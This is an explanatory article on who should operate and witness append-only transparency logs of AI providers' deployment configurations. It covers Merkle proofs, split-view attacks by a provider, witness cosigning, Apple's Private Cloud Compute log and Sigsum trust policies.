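# Who should operate and witness logs of AI deployment configuration

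## What does a log of AI deployment configuration record, and who takes part in it?

A configuration log is a record of what an AI provider says it is running. The log is append-only, which means that its keeper may add entries at the end but may not alter or delete old ones, and fairly simple cryptography lets outsiders detect a breach of this rule. The provider is a company that keeps a language model on its own servers and sells access to it through a chat application or an API (the interface that other firms' software calls). The model's answers depend on its weights (the numbers produced by training), the system prompt (a standing instruction that the provider puts before every conversation), the filters that block some requests and answers, the sampling settings that govern how the model picks each next word, and the code that connects these parts. The provider can change any of these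 without telling anyone.

Outsiders want such a record because safety tests, fairness audits and contracts all refer to a system as it stood on some date, and without a record they cannot tell whether it has changed since. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide on investments in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the exercise a year later. One OpenAI model, under the same name, showed a significantly different pattern of bias the second time. Facchini could not say why, because no provider document recorded a dated change that would explain it.

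### What one entry holds

Suppose that an invented provider, Fernhill, serves a model under the name fern-3. On 14 September 2026 its engineers replace a safety filter, and Fernhill submits this entry to its log:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Service name | fern-3 |
| Weights hash | 7c1e…a04b |
| System prompt hash | 52d9…e310 |
| Filter version | 8 |
| Sampling settings | temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 |
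| In force from | 14 September 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| Signature | Fernhill's, over all the lines above |

A hash is a short string of fixed length (32 bytes with the common function SHA-256) that a computer derives from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. Fernhill can therefore publish the weights hash and keep the weights private, and anyone who later obtains the weights can check them against it. Even without the weights, a reader who sees the same weights hash in two successive entries can tell that the weights did not change, provided Fernhill is telling the truth. A hash alone is less safe for hiding a short or guessable text, because a reader can hash guesses until one matches. Commitments prevent this by mixing in a random value.

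Fernhill signs the entry with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Fernhill therefore cannot later deny having made the entry unless it claims that somebody stole the key.

Sometimes only the filter changes. Facchini found in Anthropic's documentation that the company put its model Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. A log of weights alone would not have recorded that change.

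The Fernhill entry still has little detail. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving how an API produced its answer, lists many more parts of a configuration, including the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model reads), the templates that wrap a user's message, any hidden text that the provider injects, the rule for when to stop, and the rounding rules. It defines the weights as the raw bits as deployed. This matters because a host may run a model at a different numerical precision from the one its developer released, in which case a hash of the released file doesn't identify the weights in use. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined seven hosting companies in *Silent Updates* and found that only Together AI published the precision at which it served each model.

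Abraham and Bucknall also count routing among the changes that providers make without notice. Routing is awkward to log. If Fernhill sends some fern-3 requests to one configuration and the rest to another, both are in use at once, so an accurate log entry has to specify which requests it covers.

### How the entries become a tree

The usual way to make a log append-only is with a Merkle tree, which reduces any number of entries to a single hash. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) sets out the rules for logs of website certificates, the files a browser uses to check that a site is genuine, and notes that the mechanism would work for any kind of data.

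Say Fernhill's log has four entries. Entry d0 records the launch of fern-3, d1 a new system prompt, d2 the arrival of filter 7, and d3 is the entry in the table. Write H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end. The operator first hashes each entry into a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the pair of results:

```
L0 = H(0 ‖ d0)    L1 = H(0 ‖ d1)    L2 = H(0 ‖ d2)    L3 = H(0 ‖ d3)

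N01 = H(1 ‖ L0 ‖ L1)        N23 = H(1 ‖ L2 ‖ L3)

R4 = H(1 ‖ N01 ‖ N23)
```

R4 is the root hash. The leading byte, 0 or 1, distinguishes leaves from inner nodes, so nobody can pass one off as the other. Changing a comma in d0 changes L0, which changes N01, which changes R4.

The operator now signs a checkpoint, which consists of the log's name, its size (4) and its root hash (R4). A checkpoint stays small however long the log grows. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for the signatures that witnesses add, gives an example for a log of 20,852,163 entries in which those three items take up three short lines.

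An inclusion proof lets someone who has only d3 and the checkpoint confirm that d3 is in the log. The operator sends two hashes, L2 and N01. The customer's software then does the following:

1. It hashes d3 to get L3.
2. It hashes L2 and L3 together to get N23.
3. It hashes N01 and N23 together and compares the result with the R4 that the operator signed.

If the two match, d3 is in the tree, and the customer has checked this without seeing any other entry. The proofs stay short because the number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the log's size. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports inclusion proofs of 448 bytes, or fourteen hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries. A provider that changed its configuration ten times a day would need nearly three years to make that many entries.

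A consistency proof shows that the new log is the old one with entries added only at the end. Before Fernhill added d3, the log had three entries and the operator had signed a checkpoint with the root R3 = H(1 ‖ N01 ‖ L2). The operator sends L2, L3 and N01 to someone who kept that checkpoint. The recipient rebuilds R3 from N01 and L2, and R4 from all three hashes. The proof is valid only if R3 matches the old checkpoint and R4 matches the new one.

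Suppose the operator secretly replaces d1, the record of the system prompt, with a more flattering version. This changes L1, and therefore N01. The old N01 produces only R3 and the new N01 produces only the new root, so no list of hashes can pass both checks unless the operator finds two inputs with the same hash. *tlog checkpoint*, the specification of the checkpoint format, forbids an operator from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect. If an operator does so anyway, anyone who holds both signed checkpoints can show them to others as evidence.

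The catch is that somebody has to have kept the old checkpoint.

### Who does what

Seven roles surround such a log, and they differ in what each party sees and what it signs.

| Role | What it sees | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Its own configuration in full | Each entry |
| Log operator | Every entry that the provider submits | Checkpoints |
| Witness | Checkpoints and consistency proofs | A cosignature on each checkpoint that passes its check |
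| Monitor | Every entry, but not the contents behind the hashes | Nothing; it raises alarms |
| Mirror | Every entry, of which it keeps a full copy | A cosignature that also vouches for the copy |
| Auditor | The contents behind the hashes | Its findings, if its mandate asks for them |
| Verifier | One entry, its inclusion proof, a checkpoint and the cosignatures | Nothing |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. A provider can operate its own log, and under *tlog mirror*, the specification for mirrors, every mirror is also a cosigner. The verifier is usually customer software that checks the proofs before the customer relies on an entry. It follows a trust policy that lists the accepted logs and witnesses and the quorum required, such as cosignatures from three of five named witnesses.

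Under the *tlog witness* specification, a witness receives each new checkpoint with a consistency proof and has to store only the latest checkpoint of each log. It does not read the entries, so it cannot detect bad ones.

Monitors, who check a log's entries, have more work to do. *Transparency Logs*, an introduction from transparency.dev, a project that publishes open-source log software, says they must download every entry at least once, even to look for a single kind, because an operator cannot prove that a search returned every match.

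The names for these roles vary between sources, which causes some confusion. transparency.dev calls the party that reads the entries a verifier. That is also the term in the Claimant Model, where a claimant makes a statement, a believer acts on it, a verifier checks it, and an arbiter deals with false statements. Blauzvern's *The Architecture of Accountability* applies this vocabulary to bank transactions and website logins, among other things. Here, Fernhill would be the claimant, its customers would be the believers, and the arbiter might be a regulator or a court. The arbiter signs nothing in the log, but a monitor's alarm is of little use if no arbiter responds to it.

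### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is a missing entry. If Fernhill switches to filter 9 and submits nothing, every proof still checks out, because the proofs cover only what is in the log. Certificate logs partly address this problem. The operator returns a signed timestamp for each submission it accepts, which commits it to add the entry within a fixed period, and browsers can refuse certificates that come without a timestamp. Customers could likewise refuse any answer from fern-3 that did not point to a logged configuration. But Fernhill would write the pointer, so it could point to the entry for filter 8 while running filter 9.

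That would make the entry a false description of what is running, which is the second failure. "Lies can also be recorded in logs," as transparency.dev warns. The owner of a website can recognise a certificate that it never asked for, but no outsider knows whether an entry in a configuration log is true. Only Fernhill knows which prompt fern-3 is running, and Fernhill has a reason to lie. The model name in an API response is not independent evidence, because the provider supplies it. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine providers and found none with a public mechanism for checking that the system behind a response is the one in the safety evaluation.

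Catching a false log entry requires evidence from the machine serving the model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server program that runs in protected hardware, hashes the weights it has loaded, and binds that hash into an attestation, the processor's signed statement about which software is running. An outsider can trust the hash by reading the server's code and confirming from the attestation that this code is running. The outsider could then compare the hash with the one in the log.

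The third failure is rewriting by the operator. Whoever controls the storage and the signing key can edit an old entry, recompute every hash above it and sign the new root. The rebuilt tree is internally consistent, so only someone with an older checkpoint or a copy of the entries can detect the change. Zhang, whose log records what AI agents do on a user's own computer, concedes that someone with full control of the machine could rewrite the log this way, and does not try to defend against such an attacker.

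In the fourth failure, the split view, even that person may notice nothing. The operator keeps two trees. Customers see a d3 with filter 8, while the regulator sees a d3 with a stricter filter. Each tree then grows with valid consistency proofs, so somebody has to compare what the two groups have seen to detect the split. Laurie and colleagues left that comparison out of their specification and concluded that users had to treat each log as a trusted third party. Witnesses were added later to address this problem. If verifiers require cosignatures from a quorum of witnesses, the operator has to get the same group of outsiders to cosign both trees.

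The choice of operator and witnesses therefore affects rewriting, split views, and one case of the first failure, in which the provider submits an entry and the operator loses or drops it. It does not help when the provider never submits a change or submits a false hash. The log is still worth having, because a provider that cannot retract its entries or show different versions to different people takes a greater risk each time it lies. One leak, inspection or attestation is enough to expose a false entry.

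### What the 2026 proposals leave open

*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, August 2026) makes the fullest recent proposal for logging changes in how a provider runs its models. Its argument starts from a mathematical result. Let P(w | x) be the probability that a model continues the text x with the word w, and let Q(w | x) be any other distribution that uses only words the model could have produced. If the serving code adds log(Q/P) to the model's raw score for each word, users receive words drawn from exactly Q. A different model with no adjustment could also produce Q. Someone who sees only the answers therefore cannot tell whether a slant, such as one towards a sponsor's product, comes from the weights or from a rule the provider added.

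The remedy has five parts: protected hardware, an attestation of the weights, an attestation of the rules that steer and filter the output, a tamper-evident log of signed changes to those rules, and a review by "authorized auditors". Camargo writes the signed record as

R = Sign_K( H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t )

where θ stands for the weights, I for the inference policy (the steering and filtering rules), S for the sampling settings, C for the serving code and t for the time. A "deployment manifest" later in the paper adds hashes of the system prompt and of the retrieval setup, which feeds documents to the model, but drops the serving code and the time. Between them the two lists cover everything in the Fernhill entry except the name of the service, and they add items that it lacks, such as the serving code. The paper is conceptual, and Camargo says plainly that it offers no evidence that any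 large provider steers its answers in secret.

Camargo says almost nothing about who keeps the log, and does not specify whose key K is, who stores the changes, who authorises the auditors, or how anyone would notice two versions of the log. Abraham and Bucknall want providers to make a "logged disclosure" within a fixed period whenever they change a system prompt, classifier, routing policy or similar component, but they do not name a keeper when they describe this duty either. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) do name one, Sigstore, which is an existing project for open-source software. In their design, publishers of open models sign their files and record the signatures in Sigstore's log, so that users can check that they are getting the same version as everyone else. This covers files that people download, but not the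 prompts and filters behind a hosted service.

There are five main options for setting up the log. The provider can run it alone, or run it and have outside witnesses cosign the checkpoints. An independent operator can run it, or a regulator can host it. The parties can also set up an escrowed log, in which the public entries are commitments and the contents are held in a deposit that only auditors can open. Escrow determines who may read the log, but not who runs it.

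Four criteria distinguish the possible arrangements for operating and witnessing the log. The first is trust, meaning whose honesty a customer must assume. The second is collusion, meaning how many parties would have to conspire to rewrite the log, or show different versions of it to different people, without anyone noticing. The third is jurisdiction, meaning which governments could order an operator or a witness to alter something, withhold it or keep quiet about it. The fourth is cost and who pays it, since a witness funded by the provider may not stay independent for long.

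## What can a log run by the AI provider itself prove?

The weakest form of disclosure is publishing prompts without a log. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps on its website in August 2024, and xAI put those of its Grok assistant on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in May 2025. Readers can see the full wording, which a hash would hide, but they have no evidence that the published prompt is the one in use, and the company can edit the text whenever it likes.

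Readers can notice such an edit only if somebody kept a copy of the original. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, had kept the old contents list of an Apple security guide and compared it with the new one in July 2026. GitHub makes edits somewhat easier to notice because each saved change to a repository includes a hash of the change before it, so altering an old prompt alters the identifiers of all the later changes. But the owner can rebuild the whole chain and upload it over the old one. A reader who had downloaded the earlier chain would see the mismatch, but could not prove to anyone else that the earlier chain was genuine unless the company had signed it.

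Signed checkpoints provide that proof, even when the provider runs the log itself.

### What Apple logs

Apple runs such a log for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that take over a request when an iPhone or a Mac cannot handle it alone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the system in 2024, the log holds measurements (hashes) of all the code that runs on these servers. The user's device checks the log before it sends anything:

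1. The device asks for servers, and Apple's load balancer offers a small group of them.
2. Each server supplies an attestation that contains the measurements of its software.
3. The device looks for a release in the log with the same measurements.
4. It encrypts the request and gives the decryption key only to servers that pass.

This largely solves the problem of the missing entry. If Apple installed unlogged software on a server, devices would refuse to send requests to that server, provided the attestation is accurate and the device really performs the check. Apple also writes the device's software, so a customer has to trust Apple that the check happens or find someone who has reverse-engineered that software.

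However, code is only part of a configuration. According to the same post, each request from a device names the desired model and the inference parameters. Apple's security guide also has a chapter on properties that can change while a server is running. Whether a new filter produces a log entry might therefore depend on whether Apple ships it as code or as a setting.

Outsiders may also get to see the software only after it is in use. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates come out first. Devices accept a release once it is logged, so for up to three months they could send requests to software that no outsider has inspected.

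### What outsiders can check

Apple gives researchers more than a list of hashes. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, an October 2024 Apple post, describes a kit that runs on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can use it to list the logged releases, verify the log's consistency, download the software and start it in a simulated server, though only with demonstration models. Apple has also released source code for some components and pays for reported flaws, up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code and up to $1 million for the most serious attacks.

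Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on Macs and iPhones and confirmed that it uses the Private Cloud Compute (PCC) protocol. They could not confirm that the published source code matches the software Apple ships, because Apple's builds are not reproducible, meaning that compiling the source does not yield the same file. In the published code, the server verifies the signature on a token that shows the device may use PCC, but when the researchers overwrote that signature with zeros, the server still processed the request. They concluded that the check exists but is apparently switched off. If a runtime setting switched it off, a log of code measurements would look the same as if the check were on.

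*Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, describes a flaw, now fixed, that let a researcher add files to a test server without changing its attestation.

Even when the hash in the log matches the software on the server, it only identifies that software. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, express the test that a device applies to a server's software B as

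A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ 𝓛

where m(B) is the measurement and 𝓛 is the log. Nothing in the formula concerns what B does. To demonstrate this they built two small servers that process photographs, put both in a simulated log and sent 27 pictures to each. Both servers passed every check and returned identical files. One of them also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data from which the researchers could reconstruct a small version of the photograph almost perfectly. They do not claim that Apple does this, and they did not test Apple's servers. A reader of the second server's code could have found the secret copying, which is why the release of software images matters as much as the log.

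Apple's posts name no outside party that signs the log's checkpoints. This is a little surprising, because Apple relies on outsiders elsewhere in the design. Apple says that a third party runs the relay that hides users' internet addresses, and that an observer unaffiliated with the company monitors the checks on new servers. When Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres in June 2026, it added a second append-only ledger, which lists the hardware. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple also maintains this ledger, and that Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved.

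### What Ernst & Young examined

Apple also commissions an outside examination of PCC. The accounting firm Ernst & Young issued the latest report on 25 June 2026, covering May 2025 to April 2026. It is a SOC 3 report, in which accountants give an opinion on whether a company's internal controls worked over a period. Ernst & Young concluded that the controls it examined were effective.

Those controls govern how a new server enters service. A server needs a certificate before devices will connect to it, and issuing one requires a quorum of staff from three Apple teams. Every server must pass five checks first. During this process, Apple's software also compares the server's measurements with the approved values in the transparency log.

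The examination therefore uses the log as a reference list. Ernst & Young gave no opinion on whether the log only ever grows or whether every reader sees the same one. It expressly disclaimed any opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, and it did not evaluate the three data-centre companies that provide physical security at some sites. Apple's devices, where the check against the log takes place, were also out of scope. The firm restricts use of the report to Apple, members of its security research programme and its enterprise customers, which leaves out ordinary iPhone owners.

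An accountants' review of the year's procedures gives useful assurance about hardware, but it cannot replace a witness because the accountants do not compare what different customers saw at the same time.

### One log, two histories

Suppose Fernhill runs its own log, and the fourth entry, d3, records filter 8 as before. One customer, a hospital, has a contract that requires a stricter filter, which Fernhill has not installed. A false entry in the public log would be risky because Fernhill's engineers could see that it was wrong. Fernhill instead writes d3′, a copy of d3 that names the stricter filter, and shows it only to the hospital.

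```
Public:
L3  = H(0 ‖ d3)     N23  = H(1 ‖ L2 ‖ L3)     R4  = H(1 ‖ N01 ‖ N23)

Hospital:
L3′ = H(0 ‖ d3′)    N23′ = H(1 ‖ L2 ‖ L3′)    R4′ = H(1 ‖ N01 ‖ N23′)
```

Fernhill signs two checkpoints for a log of size 4, one with root R4 and the other with root R4′. A monitor reads the public history, and the hospital's software reads the private one. Each runs all the checks it can do alone.

| Check | Monitor | Hospital |
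|---|---|---|
| Signature on the checkpoint | Valid | Valid |
| Inclusion of the fourth entry | d3, L2 and N01 give R4 | d3′, L2 and N01 give R4′ |
| Consistency with the three-entry log | L2, L3 and N01 give R3 and R4 | L2, L3′ and N01 give R3 and R4′ |

All six checks pass. Both parties started from the same R3, and neither has seen an old entry change.

A researcher using Apple's consistency tool has the same limitation as the monitor. The tool can confirm that Apple has only added to the history the researcher sees, but it cannot rule out that Apple is showing a different history to an iPhone elsewhere. There is no evidence that Apple has ever done this. Apple knows about this attack, because it forbids the operators of the website certificate logs that its products accept from presenting conflicting views of the tree to different parties.

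The deception does commit Fernhill to a lot of work. When it adds a fifth entry, d4, to both histories, the new roots are

```
R5 = H(1 ‖ R4 ‖ L4)        R5′ = H(1 ‖ R4′ ‖ L4)
```

These differ even though d4 is the same in both, and no later entry will make the two trees match again. Fernhill has to answer the hospital from the second tree for as long as the hospital keeps checking, because a single checkpoint from the public tree would fail its consistency check.

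To expose the split, the hospital sends its signed checkpoint to the monitor. Both checkpoints carry Fernhill's signature and give the size as 4, but their roots differ. Anyone can verify this without knowing what the entries contain.

If the monitor has already moved on to the five-entry log, the proof is slightly harder because the sizes no longer match. The monitor has all the entries, so it can compute R4 and L4 without Fernhill's cooperation and show that together they hash to the signed R5. This proves that the first four entries of the public log have the root R4, which contradicts the hospital's signed R4′. The evidence shows that two incompatible histories were signed with Fernhill's key, but a court would still have to find out by other means which filter was running.

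### Why the two checkpoints seldom meet

The exchange of checkpoints between users is called gossip. According to *Gyokuro* (2026), a design for private database lookups, any defence against a split view needs outside help, whether from monitors, gossip or a blockchain.

Users can't rely on gossip if they can reach each other only through the company they are checking. *Fortress* (2026) describes this problem in a service that carries its users' messages. When Alice sends Bob the checkpoint she has seen, the server can replace it with the one Bob expects. If Alice signs her message, Bob needs her public key to check the signature, and he gets that key from the same server. A log of public keys would help, but the server could split that log too.

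Customers of an AI provider are better placed to compare checkpoints, since the hospital can phone or email another customer, but they have no reason to. The hospital's checks have all passed, nothing in its records would justify spending staff time on a suspicion, and it probably doesn't know who else buys fern-3. A person using a chat application is even less likely to save a checkpoint and look for someone to compare it with.

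*VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable records of conversations with language models, rejects collective auditing as impractical, partly because the records contain private prompts and answers. This objection is weaker for a configuration log, whose entries hold no user data. VCT also has to allow for conversations that branch, so two different histories don't necessarily mean that anyone has cheated. A similar problem arises when a provider legitimately tests a new filter on a tenth of its users. The provider should record both configurations in a single log, because separate logs for the two groups would be indistinguishable from a split view.

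Anonymity is a partial defence, because a provider cannot target a particular user with a false log if it does not know who is asking. PCC requests carry no personal identifiers and pass through the outside relay. If log queries were sent the same way, Apple could still show a false history to some users, but it could not choose which ones. Fernhill's hospital does not have this protection, because its account and billing details identify it.

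### The case for leaving the log to the provider

The most obvious advantage is speed. A provider can write to its own log without waiting for anyone, which matters if it wants an entry for every request. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that records each decision of an AI service's policy filter, together with a hash of the exact policy text, and returns a signed receipt. On a laptop processor, it handled about 27,000 requests per second when it did not wait for the record to reach permanent storage. Waiting cut this to about 242 and raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. A round trip to an outside party on every request would be a serious burden for a log that records every request. But a provider that changes its configuration ten times a day can wait several seconds for each entry, so speed is a weak reason for it to run its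 own configuration log.

Secrecy is a better argument for letting Fernhill run its own log. Hashes hide the contents from any operator, but an outside operator would still learn when Fernhill was preparing a release, and perhaps how often it had to patch a filter. Apple's 90-day window shows how a provider can commit to a hash immediately and choose when to reveal the software behind it.

Responsibility is also clearer, because Fernhill cannot blame a contractor if an entry is missing or the log goes down. A provider-run log also creates evidence, since two conflicting checkpoints would be very hard to explain away. A company with many customers can't be sure that none of them will ever compare checkpoints, which is probably enough to deter casual rewriting.

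A provider that runs its own log can cheat without an accomplice. Beshane's prototype has no outside witness, and he acknowledges that whoever holds the signing key can suppress records that are not yet in a signed batch, or show different histories to different people, unless clients or an external witness compare checkpoints. The prototype also cannot detect an operator who restores an older copy of the whole log. That copy passes every internal check, so only someone holding a receipt issued after it was made could tell that later entries are missing.

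A provider that keeps both the log and the only signing key can lie to one customer for years if that customer never compares checkpoints with another. The customer therefore has to trust the provider, or trust that another customer has kept a checkpoint and will come forward with it. Cosignatures would make the comparison automatic. Meta has brought in an outside log operator for WhatsApp's AI service.

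## What do outside witnesses add to a provider's log?

With outside witnesses, Fernhill can still store its own log and sign its own checkpoints, but its customers' software accepts a checkpoint only if enough named witnesses have cosigned it. Fernhill therefore has to show them every checkpoint before customers will rely on it. Each witness compares the new checkpoint with the last one it saw, which the hospital and the monitor had no reason to do.

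### How a checkpoint gets its cosignatures

The full text of the *tlog witness* specification, *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, sets out the exchange. Each witness has a list of the logs it serves, with their public keys. Suppose that five witnesses, W1 to W5, have all cosigned Fernhill's three-entry checkpoint, whose root is R3. When Fernhill adds d3, the entry for filter 8, the following happens:

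1. Fernhill signs a checkpoint of size 4 with root R4. It sends this to each witness with the old size, 3, and the consistency proof, which consists of L2, L3 and N01.
2. The witness looks up the log by name and checks Fernhill's signature. It rejects the request if it doesn't know the log or if the signature is wrong.
3. It compares the old size with the size of the checkpoint it last cosigned. If they differ, it returns an error with the size it has on record, and Fernhill can try again from there.
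4. It rebuilds R3 and R4 from the proof, and refuses to sign if either fails to match.
5. It saves the new checkpoint and then returns a cosignature that includes the time.

The witness has to check the old size and save the new checkpoint as a single operation. Suppose it handles two requests at once, for sizes 4 and 5, and checks both against R3. If it saves size 5 and then overwrites it with size 4, it loses its record of the fifth entry it already cosigned, and Fernhill could get it to cosign a different one.

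Fernhill doesn't need an answer from every witness. A developer on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source logging project, described a log that sends each checkpoint to all witnesses in parallel, publishes it once enough have signed, and leaves a slow witness out of the next rounds. In a February 2024 exchange on the list, participants estimated the delay for a simple version at about ten seconds, perhaps three, which is quick enough for a log with ten entries a day.

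The hospital then receives d3, its inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the cosignatures in one bundle. Its software checks Fernhill's signature on d3, rebuilds the root, and counts the valid cosignatures from witnesses in its trust policy. It can do this offline, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking the hospital's connection to the witnesses, and the witnesses don't learn which entries the hospital looks up. The bundle also remains valid if Fernhill's log later goes down.

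### Where the split view stops

Suppose again that Fernhill wants to show the hospital d3′, the copy of the entry that names a stricter filter. The trust policies of the hospital and the monitor both require cosignatures from three of the five witnesses. Fernhill gets W1, W2 and W3 to cosign the public checkpoint, with root R4. It sends the hospital's version, with root R4′, to W4 and W5, which have not yet seen R4. Both cosign it because R4′ is a valid extension of R3. Fernhill needs one more cosignature, so it asks W3.

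| What Fernhill sends to W3 | Why W3 refuses |
|---|---|
| Root R4′ at size 4, with old size 3 | The size on record is 4 |
| Root R4′ at size 4, with old size 4 | The size matches but the root differs |
| Root R5′ at size 5, with old size 4 | No proof can connect R4 to R5′ |

W1 and W2 would refuse for the same reasons. The hospital's checkpoint stays at two cosignatures, and the hospital's software rejects it. W3 now also has two checkpoints of size 4 with different roots, both signed by Fernhill. The protocol allows a witness to keep a rejected request as possible evidence, but does not specify whom the witness should tell.

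If W3 were dishonest, it could sign both versions and complete both quorums, so a quorum has to be large enough to allow for some dishonest witnesses. The hospital and the monitor also have to rely on overlapping sets of witnesses. According to a post to the Sigsum mailing list, if the hospital trusted only W4 and W5 and the monitor trusted only the other three, Fernhill could maintain two trees undetected. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* still lists this as unfinished work and suggests that monitors may need to collect more cosignatures than customers do.

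A new witness cannot vouch for anything that happened before it joined. It has no earlier checkpoint to compare against, so it accepts the first one with an empty proof. Fernhill could rewrite its log before appointing witnesses, and only someone with a checkpoint from before the rewrite could detect the change.

A provider can also deceive a monitor without creating a second tree. Say Fernhill adds a false entry, d4, that it wants only the hospital to see. The witnesses cosign the five-entry checkpoint, and the hospital gets a valid proof. Whenever the monitor asks for the latest checkpoint, Fernhill returns the old four-entry one. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes this attack and notes that nobody can prove afterwards that the log or the witnesses misbehaved.

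To fix this, every cosignature now carries a timestamp, and a log that has not grown can resubmit its latest checkpoint to get a fresh timestamp. A monitor can then raise an alarm if the newest cosignatures it receives are, say, a day old.

### A design for thousands of witnesses

Witness cosigning began as a defence for people whose internet connection is controlled by an attacker. Certificate logs relied on checks after the fact, which such an attacker can block indefinitely. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed requiring the check before acceptance. It called for thousands of witnesses, so that an attacker could not realistically obtain enough keys by theft or coercion.

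Thousands of separate signatures would be slow to collect and check. Their system, CoSi, combines them into one. Let G be a public value for which computing G^x is easy but recovering x from the result is infeasible. Each witness i has a secret key x_i and a public key X_i = G^(x_i). To sign a statement S, such as a checkpoint:

1. Each witness picks a fresh secret number v_i and sends V_i = G^(v_i).
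2. The log multiplies all the V_i together to get V, computes c = H(V ‖ S), and sends c to the witnesses.
3. Each witness returns r_i = v_i − c·x_i.
4. The log adds up all the r_i to get r. The signature is the pair (c, r).

To check the signature, a verifier multiplies the witnesses' public keys together to get X, and computes

```
G^r · X^c  =  G^(Σv_i − c·Σx_i) · G^(c·Σx_i)  =  G^(Σv_i)  =  V
```

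It then hashes the result with S and checks that the hash equals c. Each witness must first prove that it knows its own secret key. Otherwise a dishonest witness could choose a public key that cancels out another witness's, and produce signatures that seem to include a witness who never took part.

The witnesses are arranged in a tree, so the log does not have to contact all of them itself. Each witness combines the values from those below it and passes the result up. If some witnesses are offline, the signature lists them, and the verifier leaves their keys out of the combined key X and decides whether the remaining witnesses are enough. When nearly all of them sign, the whole signature takes up less than 100 bytes.

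With CoSi, 8,192 witnesses took slightly over two seconds on average to sign a statement together, on a test network with a 200-millisecond round trip between any two witnesses. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. The largest test had 33,825 witnesses, but they ran on only 32 physical machines, so the slower results at that size partly reflect overloaded hardware. Syta and colleagues also added CoSi to an existing certificate log server by changing about 315 lines of code, which took one person less than a week.

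Fernhill would not need anything on this scale. With five or ten witnesses, it can attach their signatures one after another, as the current protocol does. Today's witnesses also do less than Syta and colleagues hoped. In their 2015 design, witnesses would ideally publish the statements they signed and check the contents where they could, even rebuilding software from its source code.

The choice of witnesses has also moved from the log's operator to the verifier. In CoSi, the operator publishes the list of witnesses, and outsiders cannot simply join, because an attacker could fill the group with its own servers. The Sigsum project objected in an early design document that this involves the operator in deciding which witnesses count. A Sigsum log can accept cosignatures from almost anyone, because the verifier's trust policy determines which ones count.

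### Sigsum and its trust policies

Sigsum is meant to make every use of a signing key visible, so that a software developer can find out if a thief has signed something with her key. It launched in October 2021. According to Sigsum's *About* page, the Swedish company Glasklar Teknik leads its development and Mullvad VPN pays for it.

A project poster by Möller, who works at Glasklar, gives the format of a leaf:

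| Field | Size |
|---|---|
| Checksum of the signed data | 32 bytes |
| Hash of the signer's public key | 32 bytes |
| Signature | 64 bytes |

These 128 bytes leave no room for a description. The log computes the checksum itself so that nobody can use the log to publish text or images they have chosen. If Fernhill used Sigsum, the leaf for d3 would contain neither the name fern-3 nor the filter version, and Fernhill would have to publish the entry itself elsewhere. A monitor that found a leaf under Fernhill's key without a matching entry would know that Fernhill had signed something it hadn't shown, and could ask Fernhill for the missing entry.

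Sigsum's threat model assumes that the attacker controls the signer's secret key, the servers that distribute the signer's files, the log and its key, and a few of the trusted witnesses. Such an attacker can sign a malicious file, log it and get users to accept it. Sigsum only aims to ensure that the signature appears in a log that monitors read. The early Sigsum document compares this attacker to the FBI in the San Bernardino case, when the agency wanted Apple to sign special software for a suspect's iPhone.

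The design depends on users having a sensible trust policy, and until recently they had to obtain one themselves. Users of the encryption tool age, for example, had to copy several lines of keys and rules into a file before they could verify version 1.2.1. In a February post, *Named policies for Sigsum*, Rudberg (2026) presents a simpler method. The project ships ready-made policies, and the user gives only a policy's name. A named policy should never change, so a proof that passes once will keep passing. If better witnesses appear, the project publishes a policy under a new name. One risk is that a file on the user's computer overrides a built-in policy with the same name.

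The first policy for real use, sigsum-generic-2025-1, accepts two logs, run by Glasklar and Mullvad, and three witnesses, run by Glasklar, Mullvad and the hardware maker Tillitis. Rudberg acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent. Whoever controls the parent could presumably pressure all three witnesses. Glasklar and Mullvad also each cosign their own log, which adds no check on the company a customer already had to trust to run it.

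A customer of Fernhill should not let Fernhill write the policy, since Fernhill could name witnesses that it controls. A hospital probably doesn't know which witnesses are reliable, so it would need a policy from someone like a regulator, an industry association or a project such as Sigsum.

### Who runs witnesses today

The first sizeable witness network was OmniWitness, a trial by TrustFabric, the Google team behind much of the software for certificate logs. Its volunteers watched several existing logs, including those for Go software packages and Android. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports trouble updating both the witness software and the list of logs each witness should follow.

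TrustFabric then built the ArmoredWitness, a small dedicated device with open-source hardware and software that a volunteer can plug in and leave running. According to the post, custodians whom the team trusts hold 15 of them. Spreading the devices among many people makes it harder to seize them all or coerce all their custodians. But TrustFabric is, in the post's words, the "reputational unit" behind all 15, meaning that one team answers for the whole network. A trust policy that required cosignatures from ten of these devices would still depend on one team's software.

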